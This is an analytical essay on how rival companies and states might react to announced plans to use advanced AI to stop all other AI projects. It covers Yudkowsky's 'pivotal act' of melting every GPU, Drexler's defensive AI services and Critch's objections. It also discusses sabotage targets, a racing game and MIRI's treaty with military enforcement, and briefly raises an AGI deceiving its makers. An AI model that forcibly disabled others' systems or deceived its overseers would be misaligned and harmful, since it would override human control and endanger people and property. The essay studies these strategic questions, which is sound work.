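# How Rivals Would Respond to Announced Plans to Stabilize the World with Advanced AI

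## The two plans and the reactions they might provoke

Proposals to stabilize the world with advanced AI describe what the first developers of very powerful AI should do with it to prevent anyone else's AI from causing a catastrophe. Their proponents expect AI to surpass humans at most kinds of work, and think that one badly built system could then do damage on a global scale. Under one proposal, a single actor uses its AI to stop every rival project, by force or sabotage if need be. Under another, AI systems take over much of the work of keeping the world secure, until attacking is no longer worthwhile. Either plan would change the position of every other company and government with a stake in AI, which could respond long before anyone finished carrying it out. How they would respond to a publicly announced plan is mostly a question of strategy between rivals, so many of the terms used to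 discuss it come from the study of war.

Both plans start from the worry that even if one laboratory learns to build an AI far smarter than people that reliably does what its makers want, another laboratory, at home or abroad, could still build a dangerous one the following year. In September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who disagreed about how hard it is to make AI safe, debated this problem in a long written conversation. Yudkowsky, the more pessimistic of the two, guessed that even if much else went well, there would be a period of only three months to two years when very few actors had artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do a broad range of important tasks at least as well as people). After that, too many others would have code that would destroy the world once somebody turned its intelligence up far enough. The first actors would therefore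 have to use their AI during that period to prevent later ones from destroying the world.

The numbers are a guess, but they matter a lot, because someone who expects the window to last twenty years could fully share the worry and still think there is time for slower remedies.

### One act, or standing defenses

A drastic move inside the window is usually called a pivotal act, meaning a single decisive action by one actor with advanced AI that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's example was to build tiny self-replicating machines that spread through the open air and melt every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train and run AI. Rival laboratories would keep their staff, buildings and code but have no GPUs to run the code on. Yudkowsky said he had a different act in mind that would be easier to make safe. He used the GPU example because it showed roughly how much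 power such an act needs and how far outside acceptable politics it lies.

The term "pivotal act" once covered more than this. A reference page on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the debate, defines it as an act that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. The page adds that by late 2021 researchers were using the term for events that upend the current situation and decisively raise the odds of a good outcome. One of its examples is an AI that copies the minds of fifty human researchers into computers and runs them 10,000 times faster, giving them about 27 years of thinking per calendar day to work out how to make AI safe. A rival might dislike that act but would not have the same reason to fear it, because it would not destroy anyone's chips. The narrower sense, in which one actor shuts the others down, raises the question of provocation most sharply.

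The other plan comes from K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, each built for particular tasks, with no single AI agent in charge. He noted that security already depends on services such as neighborhood police, military intelligence, arms control, and defensive weapons, and argued that AI of superintelligent ability could do the same work far better. He also sketched how people might get there. Before builders deploy anything, AI systems would compete in simulations deliberately tilted toward the attacker, with one side inventing attacks and the other inventing countermeasures. Builders would then put the winning countermeasures in place early and with resources to spare. After that, surveillance would set a reliable upper limit on what any untrustworthy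 actor could physically do, and security measures would prevent the remaining threats.

If a swarm of armed drones attacked a city, the services would detect it and bring it down, whether a government, a criminal gang or a runaway AI had sent it. Drexler called the services impartial in this sense. If the defenses are visibly strong enough, nobody gains by attacking. This condition is called defensive stability.

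Two details of Drexler's sketch could affect how rivals see it. He allowed that crude security measures might need strong interventions or strict limits on the physical resources that actors may hold, and that only well-designed measures could be mild. So the plan does not consist purely of shields. He also set aside people's preferences and objectives, along with "thorny, path-dependent questions of human perceptions", and described what preparation could achieve if unopposed, which leaves open whether rivals would oppose it.

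Some positions fall between these two. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that humanity should make a large change of course to become safer, but should not try to do so through a single act by one person, institution or AI system. He calls the alternative a pivotal process, in which many institutions bring about the change through many separate steps.

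### How a safe step can alarm a neighbor

A plan can frighten people its makers don't want to harm. The standard explanation is the security dilemma, which Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defined as the fact that many of the means by which a state tries to increase its own security decrease the security of others. He contrasted this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming law-abiding people. States seldom have such harmless ways to protect themselves.

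Jervis's example was Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain was an island that depended on trade, so it needed a navy big enough to keep the shipping lanes open. But a navy of that size could also raid Germany's coasts, stop its trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, the British objected that it could only be a weapon against them. Their foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas for Britain "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". Jervis thought the British were right that the German navy was directed against them, but that they overlooked how their own navy threatened Germany, whether they intended it to or not.

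In a 1903 memorandum that Jervis quotes, a British officer considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, when Russia might build one too. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage, and if only Russia built, Russia would gain a considerable offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain, but this was still much better than letting Russia build alone. So he recommended building. A Russian officer who considered the same cases would presumably have recommended the same. Jervis noticed that the British officer left out the case in which neither side built, which would have cost both of them nothing.

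None of this requires bad intentions. Charles Glaser wrote in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later reassessment of Jervis, that the dilemma explains how states with basically compatible goals can still end up competing and even at war. An AI developer who sincerely wants to make the world safe could therefore be in a position similar to the British navy's.

### Striking, hiding and arming

RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes preemptive from preventive strikes by motive. In a preemptive strike, the attacker believes the opponent is about to attack and wants to strike first. The textbook case is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which began the Six-Day War. In a preventive strike, the threat is less immediate, but the attacker expects the opponent to grow stronger and prefers to fight now, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility in 1981.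 International law accepts genuine preemption as self-defense but usually does not accept prevention. The RAND study treats the two as ends of a continuum, and much writing on AI, like US policy after 2001, uses "preemption" for both.

With AI, the preventive end seems to matter most. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller, who also worked on the RAND study, argues that the most relevant path from an AGI race to war is a state attacking to halt a rival's real or imagined progress. The temptation would be strongest if the rival seemed close to a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. Mueller adds that a state that already has AGI might attack to keep its lead. A pivotal act by force would fit that description fairly well, since its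 purpose is to stop others from building something they do not yet have. A rival that attacked the announcer first could be acting at either end of the continuum, depending on how near it believed the act to be.

Rivals might react to an announced plan by striking first, though the strike need not look like war. Mueller's list of possible targets includes laboratories, chip factories, data centers, power supplies, the AI models themselves, and even researchers and investors. The methods include long-range missiles, cyberattack, sabotage, assassination, and blackmail. Some of these attacks would be obvious within the hour, while others might never be discovered.

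A rival could also race in secret, whether it had agreed to limits on AI or simply said nothing. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume, explain why this is hard to rule out. Military and civilian uses of AI are often functionally identical, so outsiders could check compliance only by looking deep into a state's military and economic secrets. Mueller counts hiding AI facilities among the ordinary ways of protecting them from attack, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a government is hiding a data center out of fear or in order to cheat.

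Or the rival could build up in the open, with more chips, more weapons, bigger research programs and new allies, as Germany did with its fleet. An open buildup is expensive and can lead the other side to build up further, though at least everyone can see it.

Any comparison of the two plans has to allow for a rival that does none of these things. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders could be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then spy on the results and count on putting the technology to use faster than the Americans. An attack would be counterproductive under that strategy.

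### Companies are not states

A rival can be a competing company or a competing state, and the two have different things to lose. If an AI company announced that it would one day disable everyone else's chips, the plan would threaten a competitor's business and property. For a foreign government, it would also threaten any part of its army, economy or intelligence services that runs on those chips. Companies and governments may differ even more in their reactions to defensive services. A competing company might hope to supply some of them. A government would worry about foreign surveillance of its territory, and about whether systems that stop every attack would also stop the missiles it relies on to deter an invasion.

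Rival companies also have different options from rival states. Jervis traces the security dilemma to the lack of any authority above states that can make and enforce law, but two companies in the same country do have such an authority above them. If one threatens to wreck the other's data centers, the other can go to the courts, the police or the defense ministry, as long as these are stronger than the company making the threat. It might also retaliate on its own. Mueller briefly mentions possible attacks between AI companies, and a company could hack a rival far more easily than it could launch a missile at one. But a frightened company would mostly ask its government for help, and if its rival is in another country, a commercial dispute becomes a dispute between states.

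In practice, a company may announce the plan and a state may react to it. A Chinese official reading an American laboratory's plan would have to judge both what the laboratory meant to do and what Washington would allow, order or take over. Mueller notes that Chinese leaders might doubt whether the US government could control an AGI built by a private American laboratory. Such doubts would make a deliberate American bid for dominance seem less likely, but they would also give Chinese leaders less reason to rely on assurances from Washington.

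### Intending, announcing, acting

A rival could react to somebody's intention, to its announcement, or to the act itself, and discussions of these plans often conflate the three. A laboratory might intend a pivotal act and never mention it, while a government might announce one as a bluff to scare others into a treaty. Yudkowsky's case falls between these, because he argued publicly that somebody must carry out a pivotal act, described one he did not plan to carry out, and kept the one he favored to himself.

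An intention can do harm even if it is never announced. Part of Critch's objection to pivotal acts is that an institution's aiming at one, or merely being willing to carry one out, has bad side effects, which might outweigh the act's benefit or prevent it from happening. Intentions leak through employees, hiring, purchases and odd gaps in what an organization publishes. Mueller holds that deterrence depends less on the actual rate of progress toward AGI than on decision-makers' beliefs and expectations about it, and presumably the same goes for its builders' intentions. So a developer with no plan at all could provoke the same reaction as one with a plan, if rivals believed it had one.

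An announcement changes what rivals know and when they know it, which matters because the two plans unfold at different speeds. A successful pivotal act might leave rivals no chance to respond afterward, since a rival whose chips have melted cannot race and may have little left to strike with. Nearly all the reactions would have to come between the time rivals learn of the intention and the act itself. Defensive services would give rivals more time to react. The design contests could take place out of sight, inside computers, but the sensors and interceptors would go up over months or years, and rivals could watch, complain, copy, or attack at any point. They could also compare what the builders had promised with what they had actually put in place.

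Governments are already dealing with a mild version of the problem. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold regular talks on AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", even as the two sides compete for supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Bessent told CNBC in an interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Yet none of the senior national security figures interviewed earlier in the year for OpenAI's *AI and International Security*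 (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) was confident of predicting how AI would change relations between states, or of knowing the best course of action.

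## The case for a single decisive act against rival projects

Yudkowsky has made the best-known argument that somebody must carry out a pivotal act. He set it out most fully in *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), a numbered list of the reasons he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He rules out the milder options one at a time until only something drastic is left.

### Ruling out the milder options

The first option is for careful developers not to build AGI. Yudkowsky objected that GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so weaker and weaker actors will become able to build it. He guessed that within two years of the first actor gaining the ability to destroy the world, five more would have it. He thought that if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely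 across the whole Earth, which he clearly did not expect. He also noted that the leaders of some large laboratories, such as Facebook's, openly disdained talk of AI safety.

Developers could build only AI that is too weak to do harm, but that would not stop anyone else from building a stronger one. Yudkowsky wrote that a sponge is also very safe, but that making one does not prevent Facebook's laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He made the same objection to deploying GPT-4 on Twitter to improve public debate with scientifically literate arguments.

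The remaining hope is a task that an AI could do while still too weak to be dangerous, but that would stop every other project. Yudkowsky calls this a pivotal weak act and says there is no such thing. If people could stop the other projects with their current abilities, they could do it today. They can't, because the people running those projects don't want to stop and are about as capable as anyone trying to stop them. Stopping them would therefore take an AI that can work out things people cannot. He thinks such an AI is dangerous whatever job its makers give it, because skill at one hard task carries over to others, just as a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

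The remaining option is for the first group or groups with AGI to use it, while there are still few of them, to do something powerful enough to stop the rest. A serious mistake in the system could kill everyone, and they would have to get it right the first time. They could not rehearse the act either. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all the GPUs, because people will notice. A failed attempt would reveal the plan to foreign governments while their chips still worked, which is probably the worst time for them to find out.

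His standard for success is also low. He would accept an AGI that carried out a task of this kind with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He considers that an enormous improvement because he thinks the likely alternative is that everyone dies. He added that anyone who got that far could probably bring the risk under 5% with slightly more effort. A government that does not share his forecast would see only that a foreign laboratory might risk its population's lives.

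The weakest part of the argument by elimination is probably the claim that no mild act exists. Yudkowsky argues that people have looked for one and failed, and that there is no particular reason one should exist. But he was mostly considering what a developer could do with an AI, and gave much less attention to what governments could do with laws, inspectors and armies.

Yudkowsky also preferred the more provocative kind of act on technical grounds. In their 2021 debate, he and Ngo discussed whether the first AGI could instead speed up research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to reliably do what its makers intend. Competing developers would have little reason to fear that. Yudkowsky thought it would be more dangerous than engineering tiny machines, since the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. If he is right, the act that is easiest to make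 safe may be one of those other states would be least willing to tolerate.

### An example in place of the real plan

Yudkowsky's example of burning all the GPUs is a stand-in, which he described in 2022 as a mild overestimate of the power the real act would need. He explained that it has to be an overestimate because, if nothing less would do, burning all the GPUs would be the right answer and he could not honestly deny advocating it. He also uses the example to test other people's alignment proposals, asking how each would help align an AI able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. He says many clever-sounding proposals fail this test.

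A foreign government would notice two problems with the example. Yudkowsky acknowledged in online comments that machines able to find and melt GPUs all over the Earth could probably melt other things with little extra difficulty, or credibly threaten to. Other commenters pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the same work as GPUs, and that chip designers could study the machines and build chips that the machines would fail to recognize. Yudkowsky agreed that the group might need further moves to keep AI development stopped, and said it would be able to make them. For him, what matters is suspending AGI development indefinitely, until somebody chooses to unlock it. So whoever carried out the single act could end up permanently policing the world's computers.

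Advocates of pivotal acts defend discussing them openly, mainly by arguing that vagueness offers false comfort. One advocate, in the discussion of *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, argued that a specific plan looks harder and more unpleasant because people can see its steps, while those who stay vague avoid planning and facing tradeoffs. Yudkowsky is blunter and calls politically acceptable plans "weaksauce" because he thinks none of them would stop the next laboratory. Other advocates kept quiet for years, in one case partly for fear of giving ideas to the wrong people.

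Yudkowsky is only partly frank, though, because he does not name the act he favors. Advocates talk about GPUs instead so that they can discuss the problem without causing a scandal. A foreign intelligence service would learn that the real plan is different and that its advocates expect the public to find it unacceptable, but it would have to guess the rest.

### Arguments over the definition

Some defenders think the term "pivotal act" has caused needless alarm. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, complained that many people take it to mean using AGI to take over the world, when it has a much more specific meaning. One of his examples, which he calls "Omniscient ML Researchers", needs no single controlling structure. The broad definition on the LessWrong reference page allows for such an act.

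The definition is also stricter than many people assume. It excludes useful work such as curing cancer, to keep advocates of modest projects from calling them pivotal because they might help a little. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* also objects to using the term for things that delay AGI by a few years or decades. A reply there pointed out that a delay can qualify if somebody has a second plan to use the time. If that plan needs humanity to survive for six years after the first AGI, a six-year delay is enough. Without a second plan, the group has to be able to maintain the delay for as long as it takes. A rival state might put up with a six-year interruption but would resist one with no end date.

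Another critic in the same discussion wanted to drop the term because it encourages people to look for heroic interventions. The critic compared AI to a nuclear power plant. A special forces team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the reactor down, but plants mostly stay safe because engineers build many layers of protection into them. Defenders replied that AGI is a new kind of event, and that a general rule about complex systems is little help in judging whether AGI is an exception. I don't think either side can settle this by analogy, because they disagree about whether the layers would be in place before a disaster that kills everyone.

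The ambiguity of "pivotal act" could itself provoke rivals. A laboratory could say it intended a pivotal act and mean faster safety research, while its competitors and foreign governments took it to mean an attack on their chips.

### Who should hold that much control

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, has answered the obvious objection that no small group should have this much control over everyone's future. He agrees that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better. Since there isn't one, he says, the job falls to whoever is able to prevent the catastrophe, and he doubts that a committee would do it well.

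Soares then argues that the group has to end the immediate danger but should not decide what happens afterward. It should hand that question to some process that leaves room for people's moral views to improve, and avoid locking in its own opinions or its country's. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their morals permanently. He thinks the handover is feasible because, once nobody could destroy the world the next day, people could take as long as they liked over it.

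This is a reasonable answer to someone who worries about the group's intentions, but it would do less to reassure a rival state. Ending the immediate danger would already settle a great deal, including whose computers still work and who can lift the ban. Much of Soares's confidence also rests on the people involved. He says that serious alignment researchers take egalitarianism and a lack of nationalism for granted, and that anyone who solved alignment would have shown unusual competence and sanity. Chinese officials could not check any of this and would also have to consider that the researchers might not stay in charge of the AI.

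### Does it have to be one developer?

Even if every step of Yudkowsky's argument holds, it shows only that somebody must stop the others, not who. In the 2021 debate he spoke of the "first actor or actors", and in *AGI Ruin* of a time when those with AGI are "few or one", so several companies or governments could act together. The case for a single developer depends on his political prediction that neither the owners of the big laboratories nor the governments of the countries they are in would knowingly go along with a pivotal act.

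When commenters asked who would back the team, he said he did not see a realistic way for anyone to get into that position. The best he could imagine was that Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company DeepMind, might form a sealed-off team or make an emergency pact with Singapore. One commenter answered that a small country would come under tremendous legal and diplomatic pressure after destroying so much of other people's property, and that any major government would be tempted to seize the AI and the team. Another reply was that nobody would want to threaten Singapore if its ally could find and melt arbitrary objects. If that is true, the plan works only if the developer becomes a military power that other states are afraid to touch, which gives them a strong reason to intervene before it does.

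Rivals might also have time to respond. Even if an AI designed the machines in an afternoon, people would still have to order parts, build factories and fix problems, and their contractors and competitors might notice.

Researchers who expect slower progress question the idea of a short window. They think that no project will get far ahead of the others, that weaker systems will cause smaller disasters first, and that careful projects can use these warnings to improve and spread good practice. On this view, many projects would do the work of a pivotal act over many years. Some of these researchers accept that a developer who got far ahead should act, but think this is unlikely. The case for a single developer therefore depends on fast progress, a large lead and government inaction together.

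### The move to a treaty

MIRI has since put its main effort into influencing governments. Its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI wanted an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. If governments were not yet willing, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, acknowledged that MIRI had until recently placed much more hope in an "AI-alignment-mediated solution to AGI proliferation", which presumably includes pivotal acts.

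He said MIRI changed its plan because it had become less hopeful that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and because the public and policymakers had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. Neither reason was that rivals would respond badly to a pivotal act. Yudkowsky and Soares had both come to believe that people should find ways to make humans smarter before attempting technical alignment. If they are right, no developer will have an AI safe enough to carry out the act, so how other states would react hardly matters. Bourgon called the new policy efforts very unlikely to save humanity, but thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to.

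The public message became simpler over the following months. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, wrote that the objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Harlan (2024), in *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*, reported an argument by MIRI's Rob Bensinger that the United States should lead an international alliance to halt the technology rather than race to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares later published a book on the danger, with an accompanying draft treaty. In November 2025, MIRI's governance team released a full proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

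MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an agreement that the United States and China would start and other countries would join. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By one estimate, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times that amount by 2025. The agreement would also restrict research into more efficient chips and more powerful training methods. It is an attempt at the one exception Yudkowsky allowed in 2022, a halt to progress in both hardware and software.

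Article XII of the treaty would let members respond to credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence with sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military attacks. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop once the dangerous work stopped. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the proposal, describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition and compares it to past alliances between former enemies who faced an urgent common threat.

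A rival state would have several reasons to find this less alarming than a developer's pivotal act. It could read the conditions for an attack in advance, and avoid one by not building the forbidden systems. China would have a veto on the council. A country outside the agreement would be worse off, because the two strongest AI powers would be threatening it together, and members would have to assist or at least not impede reasonable measures against it. But it would still know why it was being threatened and how to end the threat.

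MIRI's change of plan is only modest evidence that a unilateral act cannot work as a public plan, since its leaders could still favor one if somebody had a safe enough AI and no treaty existed. But when they wanted something to show members of Congress, they wrote an annotated treaty, while Yudkowsky still has not disclosed the act he prefers.

The treaty has its own problems, including whether members could detect cheating. When the proposal appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues (2026) judged that it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it at once, but that advances in AI could weaken it and the political will did not yet exist. MIRI suggests that Washington and Beijing could begin by jointly promising not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between senior officials, and only later negotiate limits on training.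 The talks they agreed to in September 2026 are at most an early step toward those limits. If the later steps never happen, Yudkowsky's elimination argument loses its one exception. MIRI no longer expects any developer to have an AI it could safely use instead of a treaty.

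## Why an open intention to shut down rivals could speed up the race

Andrew Critch's objection to pivotal acts would apply even if someone had an AI safe enough to carry one out. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he argued that a laboratory does harm merely by intending to shut down its rivals, because they will find out and react long before it can act.

### Harm before any act

Critch shares the worry behind pivotal acts, but disagrees that the first group to build a safe AGI should use it to destroy everyone else's hardware. He objects to force in a broad sense, including hacking competitors and wiping their data, sending tiny robots to find and destroy their chips, generating media campaigns to get them shut down legally, and threatening to do any of this.

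A laboratory that openly plans to shut down its rivals puts them in a winner-take-all contest. They stand to lose any say over the future and any chance to try their own ideas about how to make AI safe. Critch expects them to become more desperate and take more risks. He also expects them to fear for their physical safety, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong and injure the people working next to it.

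Rivals would learn of the plan through staff turnover, among other channels, because researchers who leave take their knowledge with them, quite possibly to a competitor. The laboratory could limit this by telling only a few people, but it needs staff who will carry out the plan, or at least tolerate it.

Critch also thinks the laboratory would end up with staff who are hostile to the rest of the world, and that other institutions would stop wanting to work with them. As the team grew, its members would start to distrust each other too, because a new hire with ordinary opinions might look like someone who would betray the plan. In his second post, *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he adds that the chief executive would be employing AI developers willing to violate property laws and state borders for the greater good. One of them might have a different idea of the greater good and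 slip out with a copy of the AI on a thumb drive.

Critch also predicts that if the team had a powerful AI, its members would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could shut them down or defend themselves. Rivals could predict this too, which would give them a reason to move first and give the team a reason to move even earlier.

All of this is a forecast, and Critch had no example of a laboratory that had adopted the plan and suffered for it. He was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold this philosophy. His evidence was that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously advocated it, and more whose jokes about it were hard to tell from advocacy. He wanted the jokes to stop because outsiders might believe them.

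One commenter on the second post thought a laboratory's initial attitude shouldn't matter. Once the laboratory had an AI that did what its makers wanted, it would ask the AI what to do, and the AI would talk it into a unilateral act if that was a good idea and out of one if it wasn't. Rivals could foresee this, so the laboratory's declared intentions should not affect the race. But this assumes that rivals trust an AI that does not exist yet to give its owners good advice and to care about everyone's interests. A competitor without that trust would judge the laboratory by the people in charge. And if the commenter is right, competitors should be wary of every leading laboratory, including those that have never mentioned a pivotal act.

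### A game with one risk or two

Effective Altruism Forum user yefreitor tried to model the winner-take-all part with a small game. The post, *Claim*, proposes that credible plans for a pivotal act may drive the AI race. It opens by warning that yefreitor used software for the algebra and did not check the results carefully.

Two equally capable developers each choose whether to race or hold back. Racing has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, which both value at −1. If neither races, both get 0. The developer of the first safe AI gets *w*, and the other gets a smaller payoff, *l*. The post doesn't specify these values. Suppose that *p* is 0.1, *w* is 1 and *l* is 0.8. Losing to the rival is then disappointing but much better than having no advanced AI.

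With a pivotal act, the first developer to succeed takes control of all other AI development, so the world runs the risk only once. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and a safe outcome is worth 0.9 to each on average. The payoff from racing against a racer is then 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.71. A developer that holds back while the other races gets 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62, so it is better to race.

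If neither side can stop the other, both finish their projects and the world takes the risk twice. The probability that both projects turn out safe is 0.81, so racing against a rival who also races has an expected value of 0.81 × 0.9 − 0.19 = 0.539. In this case, a side whose rival is racing does better to hold back and let the rival win.

| This developer | The other developer | Payoff if one risk | Payoff if two risks |
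|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | 0.71 | 0.539 |
| Holds back | Races | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Races | Holds back | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 |

With one risk, the payoff from racing against a racer is (1 − *p*)(*w* + *l*)/2 − *p*, and the payoff from holding back is (1 − *p*)*l* − *p*. The difference is (1 − *p*)(*w* − *l*)/2, which is positive whenever winning is even slightly better than losing. The chance of catastrophe does not affect the choice, because the rival will run that risk anyway.

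With two risks, imagine that the rival's project has already turned out safe. A developer that held back has *l* for certain. One that raced gets (*w* + *l*)/2 on average, but only if its own project turns out safe too, and otherwise it gets −1. So racing pays only if (1 − *p*)(*w* + *l*)/2 − *p* is greater than *l*, which simplifies to

*p* < (*w* − *l*) / (2 + *w* + *l*).

With the numbers above, the threshold is 0.2/3.8, or about 5%. At a 10% risk, each developer would rather that only one project ran.

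Each developer would also prefer that project to be its own, since racing alone is worth 0.8 and watching is worth 0.62. The post calls the two-risk case potentially much safer, but that depends on the developers settling which of them gives way. If they can't, the game has an equilibrium in which each races with a probability of about 91%, so both race about 82% of the time. Removing the pivotal act from the game therefore weakens the incentive to race but doesn't reliably stop the race.

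The game also doesn't show that a pivotal act makes a catastrophe more likely. In the one-risk version, the chance of catastrophe is 10% whether one developer races or both do. In the two-risk version, it is 19% if both race, and an advocate of pivotal acts could say that their whole point is to avoid that added risk. The argument that a pivotal act increases the danger depends on Critch's claim, which is not part of the game, that frightened competitors take more risks. If a contest between two racers raised the one-time risk from 10% to 14%, the payoff for racing against a racer would still be 0.634, against 0.62 for holding back, so both would race and everyone would face the higher risk. If the contest raised the risk above about 15%, a developer that understood this would drop out.

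Higher risks lead to a different problem, in which the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do. With one risk and a prize of 1, racing alone stops being worthwhile once *p* is above one half. Neither of two developers then has a reason to switch if both are holding back, or if both are racing. At a 60% risk, a developer whose rival races gets −0.24 by racing and −0.28 by holding back, although both would get 0 if neither raced. An announcement could do the most damage here, because a developer that declares it will use AGI to shut down everyone else also tells its rivals that it is going to build AGI.

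According to the post, even a small chance that the other side will slip and race is enough to end mutual restraint. That appears to be wrong. At a 60% risk, with the same payoffs, a developer should keep holding back unless it thinks the rival is more than about 83% likely to race. So an ambiguous hint of a pivotal act might not end restraint, though a credible plan for one could.

### What the game leaves out

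The value of 0.8 for losing assumes a friendly competitor who expects to share in the benefits. A foreign government that expected the winner to melt its chips would value losing much less. If losing is worth 0, the two-risk threshold rises from about 5% to 33%, and both sides race at a 10% risk even though neither expects to be able to stop the other. Fear of a pivotal act can therefore have the same effect on the race as the act itself. An announcement could lower the value that rivals put on losing, whether or not the announcer could ever carry out its plan.

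The game also leaves out sabotage. Its developers can only race or hold back, while a real rival could attack the other's project, which may be the most attractive choice for a state that is losing. The developers are equally strong, and racing costs them nothing. In the one-risk game, a developer with a 5% chance of winning would still race, but would gain only 0.009 by doing so. Any realistic cost of chips and electricity would outweigh that, so a laggard would probably quit, seek a deal or turn to sabotage. The game also keeps each project's risk constant, whereas teams in a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman can give up safety for speed.

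*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, disputes the payoffs. It argues that racing is not in the self-interest of major actors, especially powerful nations, because the usual case for it underestimates the risks, overestimates the private benefits and neglects the alternatives. If it is right, *p* is higher and *w* is lower than racers think. In the one-risk game, accepting this would not persuade either side to stop while its rival was racing, as long as winning was still better than losing, but it would make mutual restraint easier to maintain once both sides had reached it.

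MIRI's plan, around 2013, to build a "world-altering Friendly AI" itself is a poor historical test of whether such plans speed up the race. Wei Dai, a longtime critic of the plan, reopened the argument in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky did help the field along. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, reportedly first met the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. But a commenter on Dai's post pointed out that the talks and introductions were separate from MIRI's plan to build the AI. The commenter doubted that the plan itself sped up the race much, and would be surprised if Demis Hassabis had founded DeepMind partly because he expected MIRI to succeed.

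That seems plausible, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if a leading company announced such a plan today. MIRI was a small nonprofit, and few competitors would have thought it capable of beating them. The game suggests that a plan affects rivals only if they find it credible, so an announcement from a laboratory with the world's best models would be much more likely to affect them.

### Who should hold the off switch

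Critch thinks humanity should develop tools, such as non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, to destroy computer hardware if dangerous AI has to be shut down in an emergency. He favors these devices because they would do less collateral damage than explosives. But he doesn't think AI developers should be the ones planning to build them. He argues that having an AGI carry out or even design an attack on other people's property is frightening in itself, and that the AGI might be deceiving its makers.

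A developer could also get outside help. Critch expects that before it reaches AGI, it will develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential people who had thought such things impossible. Those people could then help bring in regulation, so the developer would not have to impose its own rules by force at the last minute.

Moving the off switch from a company to "humanity" would reassure rival companies more than rival states. Critch's examples of an emergency include an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely, and that nation would probably dispute the description and want to know who decides whether it applies.

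In his second post, Critch tries to answer this with the idea of a pivotal process. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Critch would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each introduced a part of it, with some designing the emitters and others installing them in their own territories. He thinks a process is safer because the world would change piece by piece, and easier because it would not keep raising alarms about one group trying to change everything by itself. He admits that it would require solving many coordination problems and does not claim that humanity will manage it.

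### Force by another route

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the immune system sounded milder only because Critch had left out the details. He asked how the "world global dictatorship" running the emitters would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He also asked whether drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan, and who would control the drones. He said he had chosen the example of burning all GPUs to be frank that such things are scary.

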